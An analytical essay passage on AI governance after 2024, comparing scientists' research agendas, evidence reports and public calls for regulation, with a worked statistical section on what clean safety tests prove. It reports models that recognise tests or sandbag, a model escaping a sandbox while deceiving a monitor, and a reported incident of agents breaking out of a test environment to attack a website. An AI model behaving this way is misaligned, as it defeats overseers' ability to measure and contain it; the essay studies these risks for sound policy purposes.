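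The argument still holds if the rivals who mattered were companies rather than nations. The International Dialogues are mainly meetings of scientists. In Singapore, the drafters also wanted the agreement of people whose employers would have to obey any new rules, and of officials whose governments would have to make them. Getting this wider group to agree required a narrower subject, which people who had already made their demands elsewhere may have thought acceptable. The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 seem to have seen no conflict between the two approaches, since their statement both asked for safety to be an area of cooperation and made demands.

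### What cooperation had followed by 2026

The group became wider in the 2026 edition. Its contributors include employees of four large Chinese companies and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. This makes the claim to common ground more convincing than it was in 2025.

The companion report on AI agents is the best example of competitors sharing something. Bengio and colleagues say it uses information from leading developers about how they keep their agents safe. This is work on best practices, the area where Bucknall and colleagues had found the least risk.

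Little joint research can be traced to the 2025 Consensus. In May 2026 Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for the research projects it prioritised, but she didn't say who had made the offers, how much they were worth or which projects would be funded. She hoped the projects would help to move the participants "from dialogue to action", which suggests that most of the action was still to come. The 2026 edition likewise presents collaboration between competitors as an aim. It is also slightly more cautious about what they can share, describing research on managing AI's risks as often an area of mutual interest "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property".

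Some joint projects may exist that the participants haven't announced, particularly between companies. Even a new paper by American and Chinese authors would be weak evidence that the Consensus had worked, because such papers were already common. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

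## The case that rules were waiting for measurement

Some of the research proposed in the Singapore Consensus would be useful to a regulator even if rivals never shared it. The *Science* paper had asked governments to require safety cases from frontier developers. A legislature could pass that law without much science, but if companies don't know how to make a sound safety case and officials don't know how to check one, officials will have to guess whether the confident documents they receive are sound. Scientists who wanted the rule therefore had a reason to work on the methods first. On this view, the research was the next step towards governing AI rather than a substitute for it.

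If this is right, we would expect scientists to have prioritized research that a regulator needs, and to have linked that research to regulation before the political setbacks that began in September 2024.

### What a safety case has to contain

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a particular deployment context. The context matters because a model that is safe on its developer's servers may be dangerous if people can download it. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, where "safe enough" means that it poses no unacceptable risk. Better tests won't settle how much risk is acceptable, because that is a political question.

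A safety case needs a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects them. A company might claim that its model will give useful help to fewer than one in a thousand people who ask it to plan a cyberattack. Its evidence might be trials in which testers asked for such help and didn't get it. The company then has to argue that the trials support the claim, for example because the testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers and customers will get the same model with the same filters. If customers can switch off a filter that was on during the trials, the argument fails, and even good results show very little about the product.

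*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses several kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. The simplest is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, which works for weak models but stops working as they improve. A developer can instead argue that its control measures are strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. If it can't show that either, it has to argue that the system won't cause one even though it could, which is much harder to test.

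In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imaginary model whose developer couldn't rule out that it was capable of causing a catastrophe or of *sandbagging*, meaning doing badly on a test on purpose. By 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers' own evaluations could no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models could help someone make biological weapons, and some developers reported the same about cyberattacks. For those dangers, these developers can no longer use the simplest safety argument, which is that the model isn't capable of the harm.

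### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a company runs *n* independent tests and the model fails none of them. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, the company looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

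The table applies the rule to an invented example in which people use a model for 10 million tasks a day and each test takes an expert one hour.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit | Expert working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 1,500 |

A failure rate of one in a thousand is tolerable for rude answers but not for workable instructions for making a virus. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the company needs about 3 million tests without a failure. It could run that many if a computer can write and mark the tests in seconds, but not if each one needs a biologist to judge whether an answer would really help, or an AI agent to work for hours on a realistic network.

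A single failure also weakens the result. With one failure in *n* tests, the upper limit rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so 3,000 tests would support only about 1 in 630. Small samples prove almost nothing. If outside testers had made ten attempts to break into a network with Kestrel, the imaginary model from the earlier section, and all ten had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, because the approximation is rough for so few tests.)

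### When a clean record misleads

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the company wrote 30 requests and reworded each one 100 times, it has 3,000 results but little more information than 30 independent tests would give, so the upper limit is closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. All 3,000 tests might be in plain English, while 2% of real requests are in a form that nobody thought to test, such as the Morse code requests that Song and colleagues mention. If the model fails on half of those, its real failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the supposed limit. More tests in plain English would lower the calculated limit without changing the real rate.

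People who want the model to fail make this worse, because they search for a request that works and then share it. After that, the past failure rate is a poor predictor of whether the next attempt will succeed. For deliberate misuse, "one in a thousand" therefore describes the testers' requests and effort, and is only loosely a property of the model.

The most serious problem is a model that detects when it is being tested. A language model could pick up clues that a task is artificial, such as a company that doesn't exist or a password left conveniently in view. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. The deception came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

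If a model recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 150 of 3,000 clean tests show how it behaves when it thinks the task is real, and the upper limit is 3/150, or 2%. If it recognises every test, the upper limit is 100%, however many tests the company runs. The company usually doesn't know which case applies, because the results look the same.

A company can sometimes use an argument to support a safety claim that it couldn't establish by testing alone. Suppose a *sandbox*, a sealed computing environment, stops all but one in 1,000 escape attempts, and a separate monitor misses only one in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, both safeguards should fail together about once in a million attempts, and the company needs only a few thousand tests of each to support that estimate. But a model skilled enough to get out of the sandbox may also be skilled enough to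 deceive the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get past the sandbox, the combined failure rate is 1 in 2,000.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several such layers, chosen so that the company doesn't depend on any one safeguard. One reason was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

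### Research chosen because regulators need it

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) appeared in July 2024, two months after the *Science* paper and two months before the California veto. It sets out a field of research called *technical AI governance*, which covers technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues argue that decision-makers often lack the information to see where they should intervene and the tools to carry out their decisions.

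One of their examples is watermarking, which puts a signal into AI-generated text or images that people can't see but a program can detect. Policymakers in several countries like the idea. But it is unclear whether current methods can do what policymakers want or will keep working as AI improves, so a law could require watermarks before anyone knows how to make them last.

Reuel and colleagues describe three uses for this research. It can identify a need for rules; for example, officials can see from progress in video generation that convincing fakes are coming. It can help officials choose between rules, such as whether to require registration or public disclosure. It can also improve their options by making a rule enforceable. Reliable tests that need only a model's answers would let outside auditors check companies more thoroughly. Such tests might also reduce the need for the deep access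 demanded in the *Science* paper, so technical progress could change what the law should require.

Reuel and colleagues sort the problems by what a governing body needs to be able to do, and by whether it needs to do it to data, computing power, models, or systems in use. To enforce a limit on large training runs, a regulator would have to know where the chips are and be able to tell from a data centre's activity whether it is training a model. Reuel and colleagues list both as open problems. They also have a category for turning legal and ethical goals into technical requirements, which is necessary whenever a law says only that security must be "adequate".

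This supports the view that research was part of governance, and political disappointment can't have prompted it. Bengio co-wrote the paper, and at least five of his co-authors, including Bucknall and Stephen Casper, worked on the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, Casper as a lead writer. Bengio's co-authorship shows less about his own views than it might, because the paper states that most of its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

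But the field covers only part of the Singapore agenda. Reuel and colleagues leave out work that directly makes AI systems safer, unless it also supports governance. The Singapore chapter on development is mostly about that kind of work, including better ways to specify what people want and to train systems that do it. A regulator would welcome the results but doesn't need them to write or enforce a rule. The need for measurement explains the chapter on assessment, and the parts about audits and monitoring, much better than it explains the rest of the agenda.

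Reuel and colleagues do not say that rules should wait, either. They avoid judging which governance proposals are desirable, and warn against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values. They say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Some solutions would conflict, since wide access to a model makes it harder to keep secure. Hardware that monitors large training runs could also help someone spy on legitimate users.

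### The state of the methods in 2026

Bengio and colleagues describe AI auditing in July 2026 as "developing but still immature". Nearly all developers test their models' capabilities, but with greatly varying rigour, and decisions about systems that cost billions of dollars depend on the results. Researchers keep introducing benchmarks, but developers game them or models outgrow them. Agents are consistently less reliable at real tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. Results can also depend heavily on the set-up, such as which tools and how much memory the agent has, so a report that omits these details may be impossible to interpret. Some models detect when they are being tested, which is already weakening trust in some results.

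Safety cases for AI are even newer. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues called the debate about them "nascent", though AI safety cases could draw on decades of practice in other industries.

The clearest statement from a developer is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. In it, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This comes close to conceding that a full safety case for frontier training didn't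 yet exist.

The company's process for checking the documents is more developed than its science. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the process in detail. A colleague who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

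Much of this could be written directly into regulation. A government could require a dissenting report without knowing how to calculate a failure rate. But OpenAI's version leaves the decision to the company's own leaders, whereas the *Science* paper proposed that governments assess the cases. The guidelines are also narrower than the 2024 demand, because they cover reinforcement learning and not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The article also reports that developers should track how often models recognise a test and set a rate at which they block further progress. That is a sensible response to the problem of the 150 informative tests, although it would fail with a model that does not reveal that it recognises a test.

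By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, in which a model does what its developers intend. It also said it could not yet "fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine over four months. They are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

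A safety case makes claims like these. A single record of an attempt would disprove the claim about internal use, but a lack of records supports it only if an attempt would have left a trace. The claim is therefore no stronger than the one about detecting the reasoning. The arrangement also has limits as an independent check. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the project but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

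Measurement was still a weak point when OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company said on 30 November that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. It suggested using *perplexity* alongside other evaluations to mark the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words has a perplexity of 10.

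The proposal has the form of a rule, but its measure is poor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. A regulator who adopted this threshold today would have to rely on each company to report whether its model had crossed it.

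### Whether rules have to wait

Governments have often regulated a technology before anyone could measure its risks well. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, the United States began requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The streptomycin trial that became a model for randomised drug testing appeared ten years later. American civilian nuclear reactors have needed licences since 1954, but the first full study of the probability of a serious reactor accident came in 1975. In between, regulators relied on wide safety margins, strong containment buildings and sites away from large cities. The rules were crude, and they gave companies a reason to pay for better measurements.

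Calls for more science can also continue indefinitely. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for further research into whether smoking causes disease. The same can happen with AI without any dishonesty, because tests made for old models become inadequate for new ones. A government that waits for mature tests of the current models will get them, if at all, only after companies have replaced those models.

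Lawmakers have not waited for settled measurement methods before passing AI laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses severe risks under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act, and says the company will change its approach as its methods and the legal requirements change. OpenAI is thus already carrying out legal duties with methods it expects to change.

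OpenAI doesn't generally argue for waiting either. Less than three weeks before the company called safety cases aspirational, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and preferred "meaningful action over policy perfection". The company has been more cautious about what international standards should lead to. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its hope that they will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", which officials need to judge a safety case. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that such standards would not automatically create licensing or require approval before release. Better measurement would make licensing more practical, but some supporters of better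 measurement may be satisfied with measurement alone.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus remarks that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that rules must wait for measurement. If the remark is true, a law could have given developers a reason to use those methods without waiting for better ones.

A fair reply is that this is true of some risks and not others. In most incidents so far, people can recognise the harm, count the cases and see whether a remedy works. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues are still asking for evaluations that work on a model that knows it is being tested and may hide what it can do, and for ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. No existing method could show that such a model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping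 its developer's control. A law requiring such proof would either stop development or encourage companies to claim proof they do not have.

Even without good measurement, a rule can still stop an activity or at least restrict it. OpenAI thinks frontier models should train with no live internet access because it can't yet measure how far to trust them. An inspector can check whether a cluster is connected to the internet without knowing anything about the model's intentions. Poor measurement is a reason to choose rules carefully, and for the most serious risks it favours blunt rules over finely graded ones.

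In 2024 the scientists treated weak tests as a reason to regulate, so the six of them on the 2025 planning committee probably didn't think a year later that governments should wait for better tests. They could more plausibly have thought that better tests would make the rules cheaper to obey and harder to evade. That would explain why so much of the Singapore agenda is about testing and auditing, but not why it omits whistleblower protection, which better measurement can't provide.

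## The case that the demands continued in other documents

The scientists may not have withdrawn their governance demands. On this view, the same people write evidence reports, research agendas and public appeals, but for different purposes. The statements Bengio signs as an advocate would therefore be better evidence of whether he still favours regulation than a list of research problems.

If this is right, the scientists would have made demands in some documents but not others even before the political setbacks, and would have kept making them after May 2025.

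### Two documents in one month

In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues asked governments for registration, safety cases and a power to halt development. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version of what is now the International AI Safety Report, appeared within days of that paper and made no policy recommendations.

Six people worked on both the interim report and the *Science* paper. Bengio chaired the report, Sören Mindermann was its scientific lead, and Russell, Song, Yao and Zhang were senior advisers. The two texts cover many of the same topics, including weak tests, misuse and loss of control. The interim report notes that there are technical methods for reducing risk that "developers can employ and regulators can require", and that all of them have limitations, but it does not say whether regulators should require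 them. In *Science*, the same six people said that regulators should. The scientists were therefore already keeping evidence and demands separate before any of the political setbacks.

### Why the evidence report makes no recommendations

The governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 wanted a shared account of the science. Thirty countries, including China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, nominated members of an advisory panel for the interim report, as did the European Union and the United Nations. The British government supplied part of the secretariat and holds the report's copyright. Bengio writes that it was important to him that it agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

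These arrangements suggest why the report leaves out recommendations. The American panel member, who worked for the Department of Commerce, could agree that current tests may miss a dangerous ability, but he could hardly help advise Congress to license AI developers. Recommendations would also have given thirty governments a reason to argue over wording, and made the writers' independence much harder to protect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar restriction, and some of its authors campaign for climate laws in their own names.

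According to the report's disclaimer, it doesn't represent the views of its chair, Bengio, though he has ultimate responsibility for it. This is a fair description of his position, since he is responsible for whether the report summarizes the evidence soundly, and his own views on what to do about that evidence are separate.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025 with 96 contributing experts, up from 75. Hinton joined as a senior adviser, bringing the number of *Science* authors involved to seven. The report's opening pages state that it "does not recommend specific policies".

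Work on the text ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them under his own name. He acknowledged that o3 had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought was out of reach until recently, and he warned that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without much scientific evidence. He still kept to the document's rules, and the urgent priority he named was for AI researchers to produce that evidence.

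In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe policymakers' problem as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They don't say which mistake is worse, so their report is consistent with the earlier consensus paper in *Science*, where Bengio and colleagues said that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation".

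The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition. It concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed it because careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and because a new United Nations scientific panel on AI can deal with the wider concerns.

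A sceptic might also suspect a political reason, since bias had become an unwelcome subject in Washington. If the narrower scope was meant to keep the American government involved, it failed. The United States is no longer listed among the countries that nominated panel members, though it had nominated the same Commerce Department official for both earlier versions.

The narrowing brought the report closer in subject to the *Science* paper, which was also about extreme risks from the most capable systems. The report describes, but does not recommend, several measures the paper had demanded, such as companies' safety frameworks, which, according to the report, a few jurisdictions are beginning to require by law. Over three versions, the report's omissions have matched its mandate much more closely than they have matched the political climate.

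### The call for red lines

The evidence reports show only that scientists can leave demands out of one kind of document without having given them up. The case that they kept making demands also needs examples of later ones, and the first large one came less than five months after the Singapore meeting.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. It began with more than 200 prominent signatories and now has more than 300, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

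At least ten of the people who wrote the *Science* paper signed the call for binding international rules: Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Song, Xue, Zhang, Hadfield, Harari and Mindermann. So did at least six of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore planning committee (Bengio, Russell, Song, Xue, Zhang and Tegmark), who had just led the work on a document that excluded policy. They probably would not have asked for such rules so soon afterwards if they had come to think them undesirable or not worth asking for.

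The signatories also included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, who was in charge of information security at Anthropic; and Ian Goodfellow, who works at Google DeepMind. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Some people at competing companies were therefore willing to support a governance demand, which counts against the idea that only research could unite them.

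But a company's employee could easily support this demand, because the call doesn't define any of the lines. The organisers give examples in their FAQ. One would forbid letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Another repeats the Beijing scientists' red line on autonomous replication or improvement. A third would ban any system that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it. The organisers add that the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions.

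In the same list of questions, the organisers suggest enforcing the lines through a treaty, an international body to verify compliance, and national regulators that would license advanced AI systems, conduct mandatory audits and impose severe penalties. This is at least as strict as the regime proposed in *Science*. However, the organisers warn that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. The answers also refer to events in 2026, so the organisers have changed them since the first people signed. Xue's signature therefore shows that he wants an enforceable agreement, but not that he wants licensing.

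The call continues one part of the 2024 plan fairly directly. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to draw on companies' if-then commitments when setting common standards. The call's signatories want the red lines to "build upon and enforce" existing voluntary commitments, so that all advanced AI providers are held to the same thresholds.

By mid-2026 the organisers reported six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. They said the same six dangers had come up at every workshop, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. This is progress towards a list, but workshops can't bind states. The organisers hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them with a statement. Either would only begin work on the agreement that the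 signatories had wanted completed by then.

### The prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, another group issued a shorter and much stricter demand, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

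The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Harari among the signatories, so at least four of the *Science* authors signed. Bengio and Russell had been on the Singapore committee with Tegmark, the institute's president. The other signatories were a mixed group, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

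In one respect the 2025 statement goes further than anything in the *Science* paper. The paper asked governments to be ready to halt an exceptionally capable system in response to worrying capabilities. The statement would make work on superintelligence illegal from the outset and keep it illegal until the two conditions were met.

Hardin quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", but his reasoning is close to that behind the safety case, because in both the builder may not go ahead until there are good grounds for thinking the system safe. In a safety case, however, one company has to convince one regulator about one system, whereas the statement requires most scientists and much of the public to accept a whole technology, without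 specifying who would decide when they had.

The statement doesn't name anyone to impose the prohibition either. Presumably governments would have to, so it counts as a governance demand, but legislators would first have to settle the definition of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute describes it on the statement's website as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release says "most". A system that significantly outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks would be prohibited only under the press release's definition.

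Public buy-in is no easier to define. The institute released the statement with a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A poll is one way to measure buy-in, but a law would have to specify which country's public counts and how large a majority is enough.

An undated count on the statement's website gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition. The signatures are good evidence of support for the demand but no evidence of agreement about how to enforce it, because signatories weren't asked about enforcement.

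### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, some of the scientists returned to the format of the *Science* paper in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Both papers have a fixed group of authors, argue from evidence and list proposals. Seven of the new paper's 22 authors had co-written the earlier one: Hinton, Bengio, Song, Torr, McIlraith, Clune and Mindermann. Bengio and Song had also been on the Singapore planning committee.

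The other authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. These three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Their involvement is still a notable change from 2023, when the authors could point out that industry had played no part in their text.

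An *intelligence explosion* would occur if AI systems took over the work of improving AI and compressed years of progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues think this is uncertain but possible. They note that Anthropic's systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

#### Why they want companies' data

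Whether AI progress accelerates or slows depends largely on a quantity called the *returns to research effort*, or *r*. Roughly, it is the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done on it doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total research makes the software 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 87% of the time the previous one took. Each doubling is faster than the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.74 times, the next doubling takes about 15% longer, and progress slows.

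Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They admit that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this acceleration.

Better estimates would require figures that only the companies have, such as how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. The paper's first proposal is therefore that policymakers consider requiring companies to report such figures to governments and outside auditors. The reports would also cover the share of research contributions that AI systems make, the pace of progress, how people supervise the systems, and incidents involving AI systems that companies use internally.

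This is narrower than the registration the *Science* paper called for, but in some ways more precise. In 2024 the scientists asked for "key information" on frontier systems and their datasets. By 2026 they could specify which information they meant and what a government would learn from it.

#### Auditors, speed limits and pauses

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could require independent experts to evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or to work inside the company as auditors or supervisors. One of their examples is the American nuclear regulator, which stations resident inspectors at power plants. The *Science* paper had also called for auditors on site from the start of model development.

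To slow an intelligence explosion, they propose that governments consider limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Suppose a law let a company double its AI's maximum task length every six months. If its best model can do eight-hour tasks in January, a model that could do 40-hour tasks in June would break the limit, and the company would have to hold it back. This would give officials time to react, but the company might not know how capable the model was until after training. It would also have a strong reason to choose tests that made the model look weaker.

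Other options include running some automated research only on isolated computer networks, and preparing ways to pause particular research projects at data centres. They suggest negotiating international agreements to prevent destabilising uses of highly capable AI, and funding research on how to verify those agreements. They also warn that a government could misuse badly designed powers by slowing down every company except a favoured one, a danger that the *Science* paper doesn't discuss.

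Most of these proposals are more tentative than the 2024 demands. In *Science*, regulators "should mandate" incident reporting and registration, and governments "must be prepared to license" the most capable future systems. In the 2026 paper, policymakers "should consider" nearly every specific measure. Its abstract and conclusion are firmer, but only about general aims such as obtaining visibility into the companies' research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, the research centre where Chan works, omits "consider" and lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the things policymakers should urgently prioritise. The summary therefore makes the paper's proposals seem stronger than they are.

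The change of wording more likely reflects who the authors were than a partial retreat. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, and a text those two will sign is likely to be softer about regulating their companies than one written without them. Two of the paper's best-known authors also signed a blunter document two weeks later.

### October 2026 and after

On 13 October around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards for AI systems (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). They included Hinton and Bengio (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). The letter followed several prominent cybersecurity incidents, and the researchers also wanted AI breaches to be made public. This resembles the 2024 paper's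 demand for incident reporting, though that paper focused on what governments needed to know.

Bengio himself has gone further. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview from late 2026, reports that he wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI systems. Earlier that year he had chaired the evidence report and helped to lead the revision of the Singapore Consensus. Neither makes this demand, so he, at least, keeps his demands separate from his work on evidence and research priorities.

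### How much of the 2024 plan is left

The later appeals show that the scientists still wanted governments to impose binding limits. It is harder to tell whether they still wanted the particular regime they had proposed in *Science*. The table compares that regime's main elements with the three later texts.

| Demand in 2024 | Red-lines call, 2025 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Chan and colleagues, 2026 |
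|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | None | Consider mandatory reports on automated research |
| Incident reporting | None | None | Consider, for AI systems used internally |
| Monitoring of supercomputers | None | None | Consider closer oversight of data centres that run automated research |
| Outside auditors with deep access | In the organisers' answers only | None | Consider auditors inside companies |
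| Safety cases | None | None, but the burden of proof is similar | None, but safety measures could be a condition of continuing |
| Licensing of exceptionally capable future systems | In the organisers' answers only | None | None |
| Power to halt development | Implied by any red line on development | Prohibition from the outset | Consider ways to pause particular projects |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | None |
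| Liability for foreseeable harm | None | None | None |

A government acting on all three texts could send diplomats to negotiate on the red-lines call, but they would have no agreed list to negotiate over. It could try to draft the ban in the superintelligence statement, but would soon get stuck on the definition. It could begin drafting a reporting rule from the September 2026 paper immediately, because the paper lists what companies would report. But none of the texts, even in combination, would require a company to prove that an ordinary frontier model is safe before release, which was the most demanding immediate duty in the 2024 paper.

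The number of signatories may explain why some of these texts are vaguer than others, but it doesn't explain every difference. Twenty-five authors could agree on what a safety case should contain, three hundred public figures on the need for red lines, and more than 70,000 people on one sentence. But the September 2026 paper had fewer authors than the *Science* paper and is still less demanding about ordinary frontier models. Part of the reason is probably its narrower subject, since a paper about automated research has no particular need to discuss liability for a chatbot that helps a hacker. Its authors' employers are probably another part.

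The footnotes of the September paper fit well with the idea of a division of labour. Chan and colleagues cite the 2026 evidence report when they describe how people might lose control of AI, then make the kind of proposals that the report can't. They also cite the *Science* paper when describing the risks, but not in their section on policy, although seven of them had helped to write it.

### What would count against the view

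This explanation could become impossible to refute. If a lack of demands is always attributed to the type of document, and every document with demands counts as support, nothing the scientists write could show that they had withdrawn a demand.

At least six of the eight committee members who led the Singapore work went on to sign the red-lines call, so they kept making demands themselves rather than leaving that to colleagues who had stayed away. If none of them had signed it, or anything like it, the case that scientists had retreated from such demands would have been much stronger.

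The specific demands are a harder test of this case. If the same scientists wrote another general plan for governing frontier AI and left out safety cases and licensing, the type of document couldn't explain the omission. None of the three later texts is quite such a plan, since two are short public appeals and the third concerns one danger, so they don't show whether the scientists had abandoned licensing or still wanted it.

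Private evidence could also count against the view. If an early draft of the September paper had "should require" where the published version has "should consider", it would show that the authors had lowered their demands. Their correspondence might show whether they did so to satisfy the companies' employees or because they expected governments to refuse.

Even if the demands continued in other documents, that explains only why the scientists could leave them out of the Singapore Consensus without giving them up. It doesn't explain why they chose to write a research agenda in the spring of 2025. Politics, the wish for common ground and the need for better measurements could each have influenced that choice.

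## One group over time, in the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Comparing the five statements that the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued from October 2023 to April 2026 is fairer than comparing a research agenda with a plan for governments. If scientists in general had given up on governance demands by the spring of 2025, the demands should fade from the July 2025 and April 2026 statements. They should continue if only the format of the Singapore meeting kept them out of its document.

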